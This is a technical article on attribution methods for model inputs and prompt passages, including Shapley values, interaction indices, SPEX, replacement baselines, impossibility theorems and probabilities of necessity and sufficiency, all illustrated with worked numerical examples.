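The model needs passage A and at least one of passages B and C (A AND (B OR C)). If the passages are added one at a time, each passage's Shapley value is the share of the six possible orders in which adding it first gives the model enough to answer. For A, this happens in the four orders where A is not first. For B, it happens only in the order A, B, C, and for C only in the order A, C, B. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

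Removing both B and C stops the answer just as surely as removing A, but someone who reads these scores could easily conclude that B and C hardly matter. Removing only one of them seems to confirm this, since the answer survives. Treated as a single block, B and C have a Shapley value of 1/2, although their separate scores add up to only 1/3. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) show in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that such mismatches come from interactions that involve some members of a block but not all of them. Here, A interacts with B when C is absent and with C when B is absent.

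The four-run test can also mislead if C stays in the prompt while the tester examines A and B. The answer then survives without B and fails without A, so the interaction term is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, and A appears to produce the answer on its own. With C out of the prompt, the same test gives +1. The group check also fails here, because removing all three passages lowers the score by 1, which equals the sum of the drops from removing each one alone (1, 0 and 0). MacLeod and colleagues warn that such a match can mean that interactions cancel.

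Lists of input sets describe this prompt better than scores do. The minimal breaking sets, the smallest sets whose removal prevents the answer, are {A} and {B, C}. The minimal sufficient sets, the smallest sets that guarantee the answer whatever happens to the other inputs, are {A, B} and {A, C}. For a conjunctive pair, the breaking sets are {1} and {2}, and the only sufficient set is {1, 2}. For a redundant pair, the only breaking set is {1, 2}, and the sufficient sets are {1} and {2}.

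An additive score produces lists only after someone sets a threshold. In Mothilal and colleagues' example, the inputs are worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. This produces exactly the same lists as A AND (B OR C), even though every interaction term in the sum is zero.

### How each list determines the other

Researchers in formal explanation call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, because it explains why the model gave this output. They call a minimal breaking set a contrastive explanation, because it explains why the model did not give another output. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the minimal hitting sets of all the explanations of one kind are the explanations of the other kind, so a complete list of either determines the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a list, and it is minimal if removing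 any member would leave it with no member of some set in the list.

Every sufficient set shares at least one member with every breaking set. Suppose {A, B} is sufficient but has no member in common with some breaking set. Removing that breaking set would leave A and B in place, so the answer would have to both survive and fail. Conversely, a set that shares a member with every breaking set is sufficient, because no breaking set lies entirely outside it and so no removal outside it can stop the answer.

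Picking one member from each of the breaking sets {A} and {B, C} gives the sufficient sets {A, B} and {A, C}. Doing the same with the sufficient sets gives back {A} and {B, C}, along with larger sets that contain A and so are not minimal. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the consequence that an input appears in some minimal breaking set if and only if it appears in some minimal sufficient set. B and C therefore count as relevant under both kinds of set, although removing either one alone gives it a score of 0.

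If adding passages never spoils an answer, finding one set of either kind takes about one run per passage. To find a sufficient set, the search starts from the full prompt and deletes each passage whose removal leaves the answer intact. If it tests B first, it deletes B, keeps C because the answer now depends on it, and keeps A. To find a breaking set, the search starts from an empty prompt and restores each passage that doesn't bring the answer back. In both cases, the set it finds depends on the order in which it tests the passages.

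Listing all of them can take far longer. Suppose an answer needs ten facts and the prompt states each one twice. The answer then has ten minimal breaking sets, one for each fact, but 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, because either of two passages can supply each fact. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) says that it is often faster to compute the contrastive explanations first and derive a smallest abductive one from them. The last step is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance efficiently, though modern solvers can handle many practical ones.

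The proofs depend on a strict definition of sufficiency, under which the answer must survive every change outside the set. Many experiments check only one change, deleting everything else. In the both-or-neither row of the table, the empty set would count as sufficient by that check because the model answers with no passages, even though adding just one passage stops it from answering. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* has the same difficulty with average predictions. It defines a set as sufficient if keeping it holds the average prediction close to the original, and as necessary if averaging it out brings the prediction close to a baseline. Its proof that a sufficient set and a necessary set overlap requires that one of them keep its property whenever it is enlarged.

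### What interaction indices report

An interaction index gives scores to groups of inputs as well as to single ones. The simplest is the Möbius coefficient, also called the Harsanyi dividend:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L),

where the sum runs over every subset L of S. For a pair it equals the interaction term in an otherwise empty prompt. For A AND (B OR C), the coefficients are +1 for {A, B}, +1 for {A, C} and −1 for all three, which corrects for counting the answer twice when both B and C are present. Zheng and colleagues prove that the Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the members of its group, so A gets ½ + ½ − 1/3 = 2/3.

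The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction term over what else the prompt contains. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the formula, which for a pair i, j among d inputs is

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ (d − |T| − 2)! |T|! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ],

with T running over every set of the other inputs. In the three-passage prompt it gives +½ to A with B, +½ to A with C and −½ to B with C. The signs correctly show that A complements the other two and that B and C can replace each other.

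Two other indices score groups only up to a chosen size. Shapley-Taylor gives groups below that size their Möbius coefficients and divides each larger group's coefficient equally among its subgroups of the maximum size. Faith-Shap, like KernelSHAP, fits a formula to all the runs, but its formula includes terms for groups. The indices all give a pair of required passages an interaction of 1, but they give different values for the chain of five comparisons from Alice down to Frank if the score is 1 with all five links and 0 otherwise.

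| Index | Each link | Each pair of links | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 0.10 | not reported |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −0.20 | 0.20 | not reported |

The negative single scores offset pair scores that would otherwise make the fit predict too high a value for incomplete chains, so the score of −0.20 is not evidence that a link works against the answer. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these families of index exactly recover the parts of a function when the index includes groups at least as large as the largest interaction. This chain needs groups of five, so an index that stops at pairs can only approximate it.

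A negative pair score is also ambiguous. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) points out that it does not distinguish redundancy from antagonism, where two inputs that each support the output cancel when they appear together. The paper therefore uses a separate redundancy score, which requires that either input alone nearly suffices and that the pair's effect neither greatly exceeds nor contradicts that of the stronger input.

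*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested how well such indices recover a known structure by training a text classifier on rules where the evidence was a single word, either of two words, or two words together. The classifier learned all three rules with at least 96.8% accuracy, but its internal structure matched the planted rule only in the redundant case. On that rule, the pairwise Shapley interaction index achieved a macro F1 of 0.901, while a Bayesian alternative scored 0.300. Macro F1 measures labelling accuracy with every label weighted equally, and its maximum is 1. The result is encouraging for redundancy but leaves joint requirement untested, because the classifier followed the two-word rule without needing both words in the way the rule suggested.

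### The number of runs

Computing every interaction among n inputs exactly takes 2ⁿ runs, which is about a million for 20 inputs and about 10¹⁵ for 50 sentences. Removing each sentence and each pair of sentences in turn from a 50-sentence prompt takes only 1,276 runs, including one on the full prompt, but would miss the interaction between A and B, which appears only when C is absent. Measuring that interaction requires a run with all three removed.

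Removing each of n inputs in turn takes n runs, plus one on the full prompt. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* shows how to estimate all n results with a number of runs that depends on the permitted error and not on n, provided the model's output changes smoothly enough when tokens are partly suppressed. This saves many runs on long prompts, but it still estimates the effects of single removals, so redundant passages would score near zero no matter how accurate the estimates are.

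In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed to find interactions by assuming that only a few matter. They write the output as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each group of inputs. A group's coefficient is the average score over all runs, with the score's sign flipped when the run keeps an odd number of the group's members. For two passages, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction term.

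SPEX chooses which inputs to delete so that each measurement is a sum of many coefficients. If only one coefficient in the sum is large, changing the deletions in a known way either flips its sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs are in that coefficient's group. After enough changes, the pattern of flips identifies those inputs. SPEX uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications to keep the identification reliable when measurements are noisy.

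Kang and colleagues say that earlier interaction indices handled about 20 inputs and that SPEX handles about 1,000. SPEX reproduced model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs singly. In one 128-sentence prompt from HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. The prompt has 341,376 possible triples, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the annotations are a flat list, which makes them a weak check on how the marked sentences combine, and that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

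For 100 inputs and groups of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It fits a collection of decision trees to the results of random deletions and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, which requires no further runs of the language model. This works because groups with large coefficients tend to contain smaller groups that also have large coefficients. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, when a group had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one of its members did too. With the smaller numbers of runs that suit ProxySPEX, SPEX beat a plain linear fit at finding influential inputs on only one of four tasks.

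A required pair fits the family assumption in terms of Fourier coefficients, which have size ¼ for the pair and for each single passage, even though only the pair has a nonzero Möbius coefficient. The both-or-neither pair fits less well, because the Fourier coefficients of its single passages are exactly zero. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do poorly on functions of this kind, where a large interaction has no smaller relatives.

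Long conjunctions are also difficult, but because random deletion rarely keeps all of their inputs. If each run keeps half of the inputs, a complete chain of five survives in one run out of 32, and a chain of ten in one out of 1,024. With 2,000 runs, about 62 would contain all five links but only about two would contain all ten. Both papers also measure faithfulness on random deletions, so a high score mostly reflects how well a method predicts the model's output on half-empty prompts. Those deletions very rarely produce the full prompt with one passage missing.

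Scores computed from trees fitted to a model inherit any error in the fit. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, a method that computes exact interaction scores for the trees and then estimates a correction from the differences between the trees' predictions and the model's outputs.

### Probabilities and their logarithms

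The interaction term also depends on the units of the score. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.01 with no passages, 0.1 with either one and 1 with both. On the probability scale, the interaction term is

1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.81,

which suggests a strongly conjunctive pair. On the log scale, using natural logarithms, it is

0 − (−2.303) − (−2.303) + (−4.605) = 0,

apart from rounding. Each passage multiplies the probability by ten whatever the other does, and what multiplies on one scale adds on the other.

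Changing the scale can even reverse the sign. If either passage alone gives a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the term is +0.61 for probabilities and −1.39 for logarithms. From the same four runs, an analyst would report that the passages complement each other if using probabilities, but that they are redundant if using logarithms.

Published work uses all of these scales, so a reported interaction means little unless its scale is given. Kim and Park's success rate is a probability. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a redundancy-synergy index built from log-likelihoods. For two sources, this index is the interaction term on the log scale, so it would give zero for the first example above. Zheng and colleagues describe log-odds as the usual choice for classifiers. Log-odds are infinite at the first example's probability of 1, but replacing it with 0.99 gives an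 interaction term of 4.39 on the log-odds scale and still nearly zero on the log scale.

Probability is a natural scale for measuring how often the answer will appear. Logarithms are convenient for long responses, whose exact wording always has a tiny probability, and for testing whether each passage strengthens the case for an answer by a constant factor. In two clear cases, the term has the same sign on any scale that rises with probability. It is positive if neither passage alone has an effect but both together raise the answer's probability, and negative if either passage alone raises it as much as both do.

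A pass-or-fail test avoids the problem of scale. If the answer counts as present at a probability of 0.5 or more, only the run with both passages passes, so each passage is necessary. With log probabilities, the threshold becomes −0.69 and every result stays the same. But the results depend on the threshold. At 0.05, either passage alone would pass, and the pair would count as redundant.

### What takes the place of a removed input

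Deleting a passage tests whether the model would have given the same answer without it, which is the right test for someone shortening a prompt. The tester can't leave out a robot's camera image or a field in a loan form, and has to replace it instead.

A neutral replacement tests what happens when the input is present but uninformative. Kim and Park replaced the camera image with an average image for their main results, and with plain grey, blurred and noisy images to check robustness. They replaced the written instruction with an empty string. None of these replacements is fully neutral. A robot trained on normal images may fail on a grey one because it is unfamiliar, and the test would count that failure as lost information.

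The same problem can make a redundant pair look jointly required. Suppose a tester replaces each removed passage with the words "document unavailable", and the model declines to answer whenever those words appear. The scores of a redundant pair then change from 0, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 1, the scores of a conjunctive pair. As a control, the tester can replace an irrelevant passage with the same placeholder. If the model also stops answering then, the placeholder is responsible.

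Deletion can also distort text. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from Kang and colleagues, deleting "never" reverses the opinion. They avoid this by replacing each removed word with a mask token. Models such as BERT learned to handle mask tokens during training, but the Llama models that Kang and colleagues also tested did not, and a prompt with half its words masked is unlike anything those models normally receive.

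Another option, resampling, takes the replacement from a different real example. The replacement is realistic by itself but can still clash with the inputs around it. The result also depends on the pool of examples, as with the loan applicant whose replacement record usually contained a bank account anyway. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the two overlapping layers showed the same pattern whether the replacement was an average or a resampled value. Because the two kinds of replacement have different faults, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

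Replacing a passage with one that contradicts it tests whether the model's answer follows the passage. This can change an answer that deletion leaves alone, because a model can use a passage it doesn't need. If the model can give the pandas command without the documentation page, deleting the page hardly affects the answer, but replacing it with a notice that the command was withdrawn may still change it.

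If one passage in a redundant pair is changed to contradict the other, the model may stop giving its original answer. Whether it does depends on which passage it follows, not on whether one passage would have been enough. In the conjunctive pair, changing "Bob is taller than Charlie" to "Bob is shorter than Charlie" leaves the order of Alice and Charlie undetermined, so a model that doesn't guess behaves as it would if the passage were deleted. The pair supports the opposite answer only if both passages are reversed.

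The earlier formal definitions allow any of these changes. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of inputs that can change the prediction when allowed to take "some arbitrary value". For A AND (B OR C), deletion gives the breaking sets {A} and {B, C}. If contradicting B or C alone stops the answer, the breaking sets become {A}, {B} and {C}. By the hitting-set rule, the only minimal sufficient set is then {A, B, C}. Passages B and C are no longer interchangeable, because the answer needs both to stay unaltered.

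## What do attribution scores tell a reader about removing an input?

Attribution scores are easiest to defend when there is a fixed sum to divide. Suppose a search service earns a dollar from an answer that draws on passages from two publishers, and wants to split it between them. It could pay each publisher what the answer would lose without its passage, or what its passage would earn alone. If the answer needs both passages, the service would owe two dollars in total under the first method and nothing under the second. These totals are reversed if either passage is enough by itself. Dividing the dollar by Shapley value gives each publisher 50 cents in both cases.

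The four properties that define the Shapley value translate naturally into rules for payment. The service pays out exactly what it earned. Publishers with interchangeable passages get the same amount, a passage that never changes an answer earns nothing, and a publisher's income from two answers is the sum of its income from each. The whole dollar depends on each of the two required passages, but their publishers can't both have it, and the results of the four runs don't favour either one.

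The payments also depend on which passages can replace each other. When the answer needs passage A and either B or C, A's publisher gets 67 cents and the other two get 17 cents each. With only A and B in the prompt, B's publisher would get 50 cents. If it then added C as a copy of B, it would get only 33 cents for the two passages. In a redundant pair, where either passage is enough, a publisher that adds a copy of its own passage raises its income from 50 to 67 cents. Anyone who pays by Shapley value therefore has to decide whether to divide the money among passages or among publishers.

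A deeper objection is that a joint effect has no true shares. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) used the example of two people building a wall. Counting bricks shows how much each person contributed if both lay bricks, but not if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar. The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the argument in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). An additive pair of passages is like the two bricklayers, and a conjunctive pair is like the bricklayer and the mortar mixer. None of a conjunctive pair's four runs shows that half of the answer came from the first passage.

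The reply is that a rule for splitting payment can be fair without a fact about which passage produced which part of the answer. A bricklayer and a mortar mixer can agree to split their fee equally without settling who built which half of the wall. This is a good reply for payments, but it means the share no longer describes what each passage did. The share also doesn't show what would happen if a publisher withdrew its passage, because the publisher gets 50 cents whether the service would lose the whole answer or nothing.

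### Equal scores and opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for models that take numerical features. The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear.

A method is complete if its scores for an input x add up to

f(x) − E[f(X)],

where E[f(X)] is the model's average output over a baseline, which can be one stand-in input or a whole set of training data. This is the efficiency property again, with the baseline average in place of the empty prompt's score. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

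If a model depends on only one feature, the two properties together require that feature's score to equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose a model rates loan applications by income alone and gives 0.5 to an applicant who earns $50,000. The baseline is a person with no income, whom the model gives 0.2, so income scores 0.3. Income scores 0.3 whether the model's rating rises or falls with income between $40,000 and $60,000, because the score depends only on the outputs at $50,000 and at zero. If the model instead gave the person with no income 0.8, the score would be −0.3, even if the model rated everyone with an income near $50,000 exactly as before.

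The proof generalises this example. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near x, then change the model's behaviour farther from x until the baseline average produces the score they want. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near x and have the same score.

They state the consequence as a limit on guessing. Suppose a reader sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model rises or falls near x. Specificity is the reader's lowest chance of being right among all the rising models, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among all the falling ones. Take one model of each kind with the same score, and let h be the probability that the reader answers "falls" on seeing it. Specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h, so

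specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss does just as well, achieving ½ + ½. The limit applies to any two model behaviours the reader might want to tell apart, including responding to a feature and ignoring it.

The theorem is about changing a feature's value within a set distance of its present value. A score can still measure the effect of swapping in the baseline value, as it does in the income example. The theorem also assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover a passage that is either in the prompt or missing. For passages, the conjunctive and redundant tables provide the equivalent pair of models. Each passage scores ½ in both models, so a reader who answers "necessary" with probability h on seeing ½ does so for both, and the same limit follows.

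Several things would escape the theorem:

- A simpler class of models. The proof needs models that can bend in different places, as neural networks can. If the reader knows that the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour.
- A baseline that lies entirely within the neighbourhood of interest, which leaves the proof nowhere to bend the model unnoticed.
- Knowledge of the training data or the learning algorithm that excludes the awkward models.
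- A method without one of the two properties. The plain gradient is not complete, and it correctly detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

A limit on how steep the model can be is not enough, because the counterexamples can respect it.

The theorem is about the worst model a reader might face, so scores could still be useful on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues test this on the functions axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, and for the baselines they consider, the score and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and a half of the time. For example, let n be 2 and let the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The slope at 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. In about 31% of draws, a falls between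 0.5 and 4, so the output is rising but the score is negative.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including wine origins and credit approvals, and three sets of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, on 20 test examples. They then checked whether the scores predicted which direction the output moved and whether it moved unusually far. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The networks were small by current standards, and changing a pixel by up to 10% of its range is very different from deleting a passage, so the experiments support the theorem but are weak evidence about language models.

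What Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to define the question precisely and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether any change of up to δ in a feature moves the output by at least ε, the tester runs the model on n random changes and reports an effect if one shows up. If the output never changes faster than L per unit, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

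1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

An output that moves by ε can't return to its old value at once, so it stays away from that value over a stretch of about 2ε/L, and each random change has a chance of landing in that stretch. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features and the same tolerances, it takes about 20,000 runs to get above 90%. Testing deletion takes far fewer runs because there is only one change to try. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, a single run without the passage shows whether the answer stays the same.

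### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation (a minimal set of features whose values are sufficient for the model's output) and irrelevant otherwise. In their example, an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

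The example has four binary features and works like an alarm with a mute switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds only if the switch is off and exactly one sensor is triggered. Currently, the switch is off and no sensor is triggered, so the alarm is silent. Triggering any one sensor would make it sound, but while all three stay untriggered, it stays silent whether the switch is on or off. The three sensors therefore form the only minimal sufficient set, and the switch is irrelevant.

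To compute the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang hold some features at their current values and average the output over all settings of the others. The table shows the share of settings in which the alarm sounds.

| Sensors held at their present values | Switch free | Switch held off | Effect of holding the switch | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
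| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The switch's Shapley value is the weighted sum of the effects, 11/64 or about 0.172. The same calculation gives each sensor about −0.120. The switch has the largest absolute value, although it is the only feature that could change without any risk of ending the silence.

The scores are correct as a comparison with the average setting. The alarm sounds in 3/16 of all settings and in 3/8 of those with the mute switch off. But someone who wants to know what would make the alarm sound now needs the last row of the table. The effect there is zero, and the Shapley value gives that row only a quarter of the weight.

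One possible defence is that the signs differ. The switch's positive score counts towards the alarm sounding and the sensors' negative scores count towards silence, so a reader trying to explain the silence could ignore positive scores. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the switch plays no part in keeping the alarm silent or in setting it off. They also looked for cases where this defence doesn't apply by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at each of their 16 inputs.

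In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in absolute terms for at least one input. This happened for 105,184 of the 1,048,544 individual inputs, or about 10%, and for about 1% if the two scores must also have the same sign. An irrelevant feature outscored every other feature, as in the alarm, for about 0.16% of inputs. These counts treat every possible function as equally likely. Trained models aren't a random sample of functions, so the counts are poor evidence of how often SHAP misranks features in practice.

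Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". This follows only if importance should mean belonging to a minimal sufficient set. Someone who wants to know why the alarm's present setting is riskier than most has good reason to look at the switch. The example is a stronger objection to the common practice of reading a high score as a sign that changing the feature would change the output.

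Another reply is that the examples are artificial. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond by constructing Boolean examples with any number of features above a small minimum. They also construct models with numerical outputs, including some with limited steepness and some that are arbitrarily smooth. Their simplest example has two binary features.

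| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input being explained has both features set to 1. Changing the second feature leaves the output at 1, while changing the first raises it to 1.5. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with the first fixed at 1, 1.25 with the second fixed at 1, and 1 with both fixed. The first feature's Shapley value is therefore ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0, and the second's is ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The second feature gets all the credit, even though changing it alone does not affect the output for this input.

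The exact zero depends on numbers chosen to cancel, but the ranking can be wrong even when they don't. If the first output is −0.25 instead of −0.5, the scores become about −0.03 and 0.22. The problem therefore isn't limited to one table, though this example doesn't show how common it is among models that people use.

### Changing the value function

The same three researchers, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, later traced the fault to the value function, which assigns a number to each set of fixed features before Shapley's formula divides the credit. Their paper *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) keeps the formula but stops using the average output as the value. In one version, a set has a value of 1 if fixing its features guarantees the original output and 0 otherwise.

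Under this value function, only sets that contain all three sensors are worth 1 in the alarm example, so each sensor scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0. In the two-feature example, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0 if a change from 1 to 1.5 counts as a different output. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score under this function is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

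Ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for certain restricted logical circuits, but the repaired scores are NP-hard to compute even for those. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also offer a faster version, which uses the standard SHAP software to score each feature's effect on whether the output stays the same. They tested it on six small decision trees that had served as earlier counterexamples. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 inputs, and the faster version did so for none.

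Those trees had more than two possible outputs, and the version that needs less computation can help in such cases. The alarm has only two, so asking whether it stays silent is the same as asking whether it fails to sound. Every score changes sign, and the mute switch still ranks first.

Neither version distinguishes required passages from redundant ones. If adding a passage never turns a successful run into a failed one, a set of passages guarantees the answer exactly when the run with only those passages succeeds. The repaired value function then gives the same tables as before for the conjunctive and redundant cases, so each passage still scores ½ in both.

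A theorem in the same paper shows why this has to happen. Létoffé and colleagues prove that Shapley values computed from sufficient sets equal those computed from breaking sets. A conjunctive pair and a redundant pair have the same two lists with their roles exchanged, so their scores must be equal. The same goes for larger prompts:

| The answer needs | Minimal breaking sets | Minimal sufficient sets | Scores of A, B, C | Answer after removing A |
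|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and either B or C | {A}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Fails |
| Either A or both B and C | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A}, {B, C} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Survives |

A has a high score, 2/3, in both prompts, but removing A from the full prompt stops the answer only in the first. A reader can infer from the repaired scores that A belongs to some minimal breaking set, but not whether removing A alone would stop the answer.

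### How often top-ranked features were necessary

In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues compared attribution scores with tests of necessity. In their first example, a model outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. When both features are 1, the total is 0.55, and setting either to 0 brings it below 0.5. The output therefore needs both features, but LIME and SHAP give x₁ a higher score than x₂. If SHAP fills in missing features with random values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, x₁ scores about 0.68 and x₂ about 0.29.

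Their main experiments used three standard datasets: Adult-Income and LendingClub, with eight features each, and German-Credit, with 20. For 200 test cases from each dataset, they ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, then let a search program change only one of the top three features at a time. They set the program to look for between one and eight distinct altered copies of each case that received a different prediction from the original. A feature's necessity was the share of the requested copies that the program found.

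On German-Credit, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. When the program could change all the features outside the top three, it found almost all the requested copies with a different prediction. LendingClub had one dominant feature, a loan grade assigned by the lender, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature almost always produced one copy with a different prediction, but the success rate fell quickly as the researchers asked for more copies.

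The sufficiency test held one top-ranked feature fixed and let the program change everything else. On Adult-Income and German-Credit, this made almost no difference to the program's success, so sufficiency was close to zero. Even the loan grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% when the program had to find copies that differed from one another.

These figures make the scores look worse than they are. The German-Credit comparison is between changing one feature and changing 17 at once. Asking for several different copies also penalises features with few possible values. Changing only a yes-or-no feature can produce just one altered copy, so if the researchers ask for four, the feature's necessity can't exceed 25%, even if changing it always flips the prediction. The fairest comparison is among the top-ranked features, where necessity mostly followed the ranking. The one exception was LIME's second-ranked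 feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education level.

The ranking was less reliable for a hospital model that used more than 200 features to predict whether a patient would be admitted. LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, SHAP ranked demographic features first, and counting how often each feature changed in the altered copies put triage information first. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced more altered copies with a different prediction than changing its top-ranked feature. An analyst who used LIME to choose which input to test first for necessity could therefore have chosen the wrong one.

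### A scale from sufficiency to necessity

Mothilal and colleagues treat necessity and sufficiency as two separate measurements. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes a single notion of importance that covers the whole range between them, arguing that either one alone can miss important features. It also links this notion to Shapley values.

A weighted average shows how such a scale can work. For a set S of passages, let v(S) be the score when the prompt contains only S, and v(rest) the score when it contains everything except S. If the full prompt scores 1 and the empty prompt 0, the importance of S is

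(1 − w) × v(S) + w × [1 − v(rest)].

At w = 0 this measures only how well S does alone, and at w = 1 it measures only how much the prompt loses without S. In a two-passage prompt, a passage's importance is its probabilistic value with weight w, so required and redundant passages again score the same at w = ½. For a set S in a longer prompt, the importance at w = ½ is the Shapley value of S in a game with two players, S and the rest of the prompt.

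The scale is more useful for sets than for single passages. When the answer needs A and either B or C, the possible choices include:

| Set | Score with only this set | Loss from removing this set | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 1 | w |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 1 | w |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A search at w = 1 for the smallest set with the highest importance returns {A}, because removing A is enough to lose the answer. This result doesn't show that A needs another input. At any lower weight, {A, B} has higher importance than {A}, so the search also finds the second input. But {A, C} is as important as {A, B}, so a search that returns only one of the two sets doesn't show that B and C can replace each other.

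## How is necessity measured when the output is sampled?

Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities computed from the text so far, so one prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "Alice" with probability 0.8 when a certain passage is in the prompt and 0.3 when it isn't. A single rerun without the passage is weak evidence of whether the passage mattered. The model still answers "Alice" in 30% of such reruns, which may lead a tester to conclude that the passage didn't matter. If the answer does change, the deletion may not be the cause, because the answer also changes in 20% of reruns of the full prompt.

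Many reruns with and without the passage give good estimates of the probability of "Alice" in each case, and the difference shows that the passage raises it by 0.5. These estimates don't show whether one particular "Alice" depended on the passage. The model might have given that answer without the passage, and an ordinary rerun can't test this because it uses new random choices.

### Three probabilities of causation

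Pearl's probability of necessity (PN), from the aspirin example, is the chance that an output would have failed without an input, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set two related probabilities beside it, again for an input and an output that each either occur or don't:

- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the input would have produced the output, given that neither occurred.
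- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the output would occur with the input and fail without it, whatever actually happened.

Let X be 1 when the input is present and Y be 1 when the output occurs. Let Y₁ be the output the case would have with the input, and Y₀ the output it would have without it. Then

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0),
PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0).

The earlier loan example, in which approval requires both a bank account (90% of people) and a guarantor (10%), shows how far the three can differ. Anyone who was approved would have been rejected if either one were missing, so PN is 1 for both. Giving a rejected applicant an account leads to approval only if that person has a guarantor, so the account's PS is 0.1. The guarantor's PS is 0.9 because 90% of people already have an account. The table also shows a model that approves anyone who has either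 one.

| Rule | Input | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Account (90%) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both required | Guarantor (10%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Either is enough | Account (90%) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Either is enough | Guarantor (10%) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

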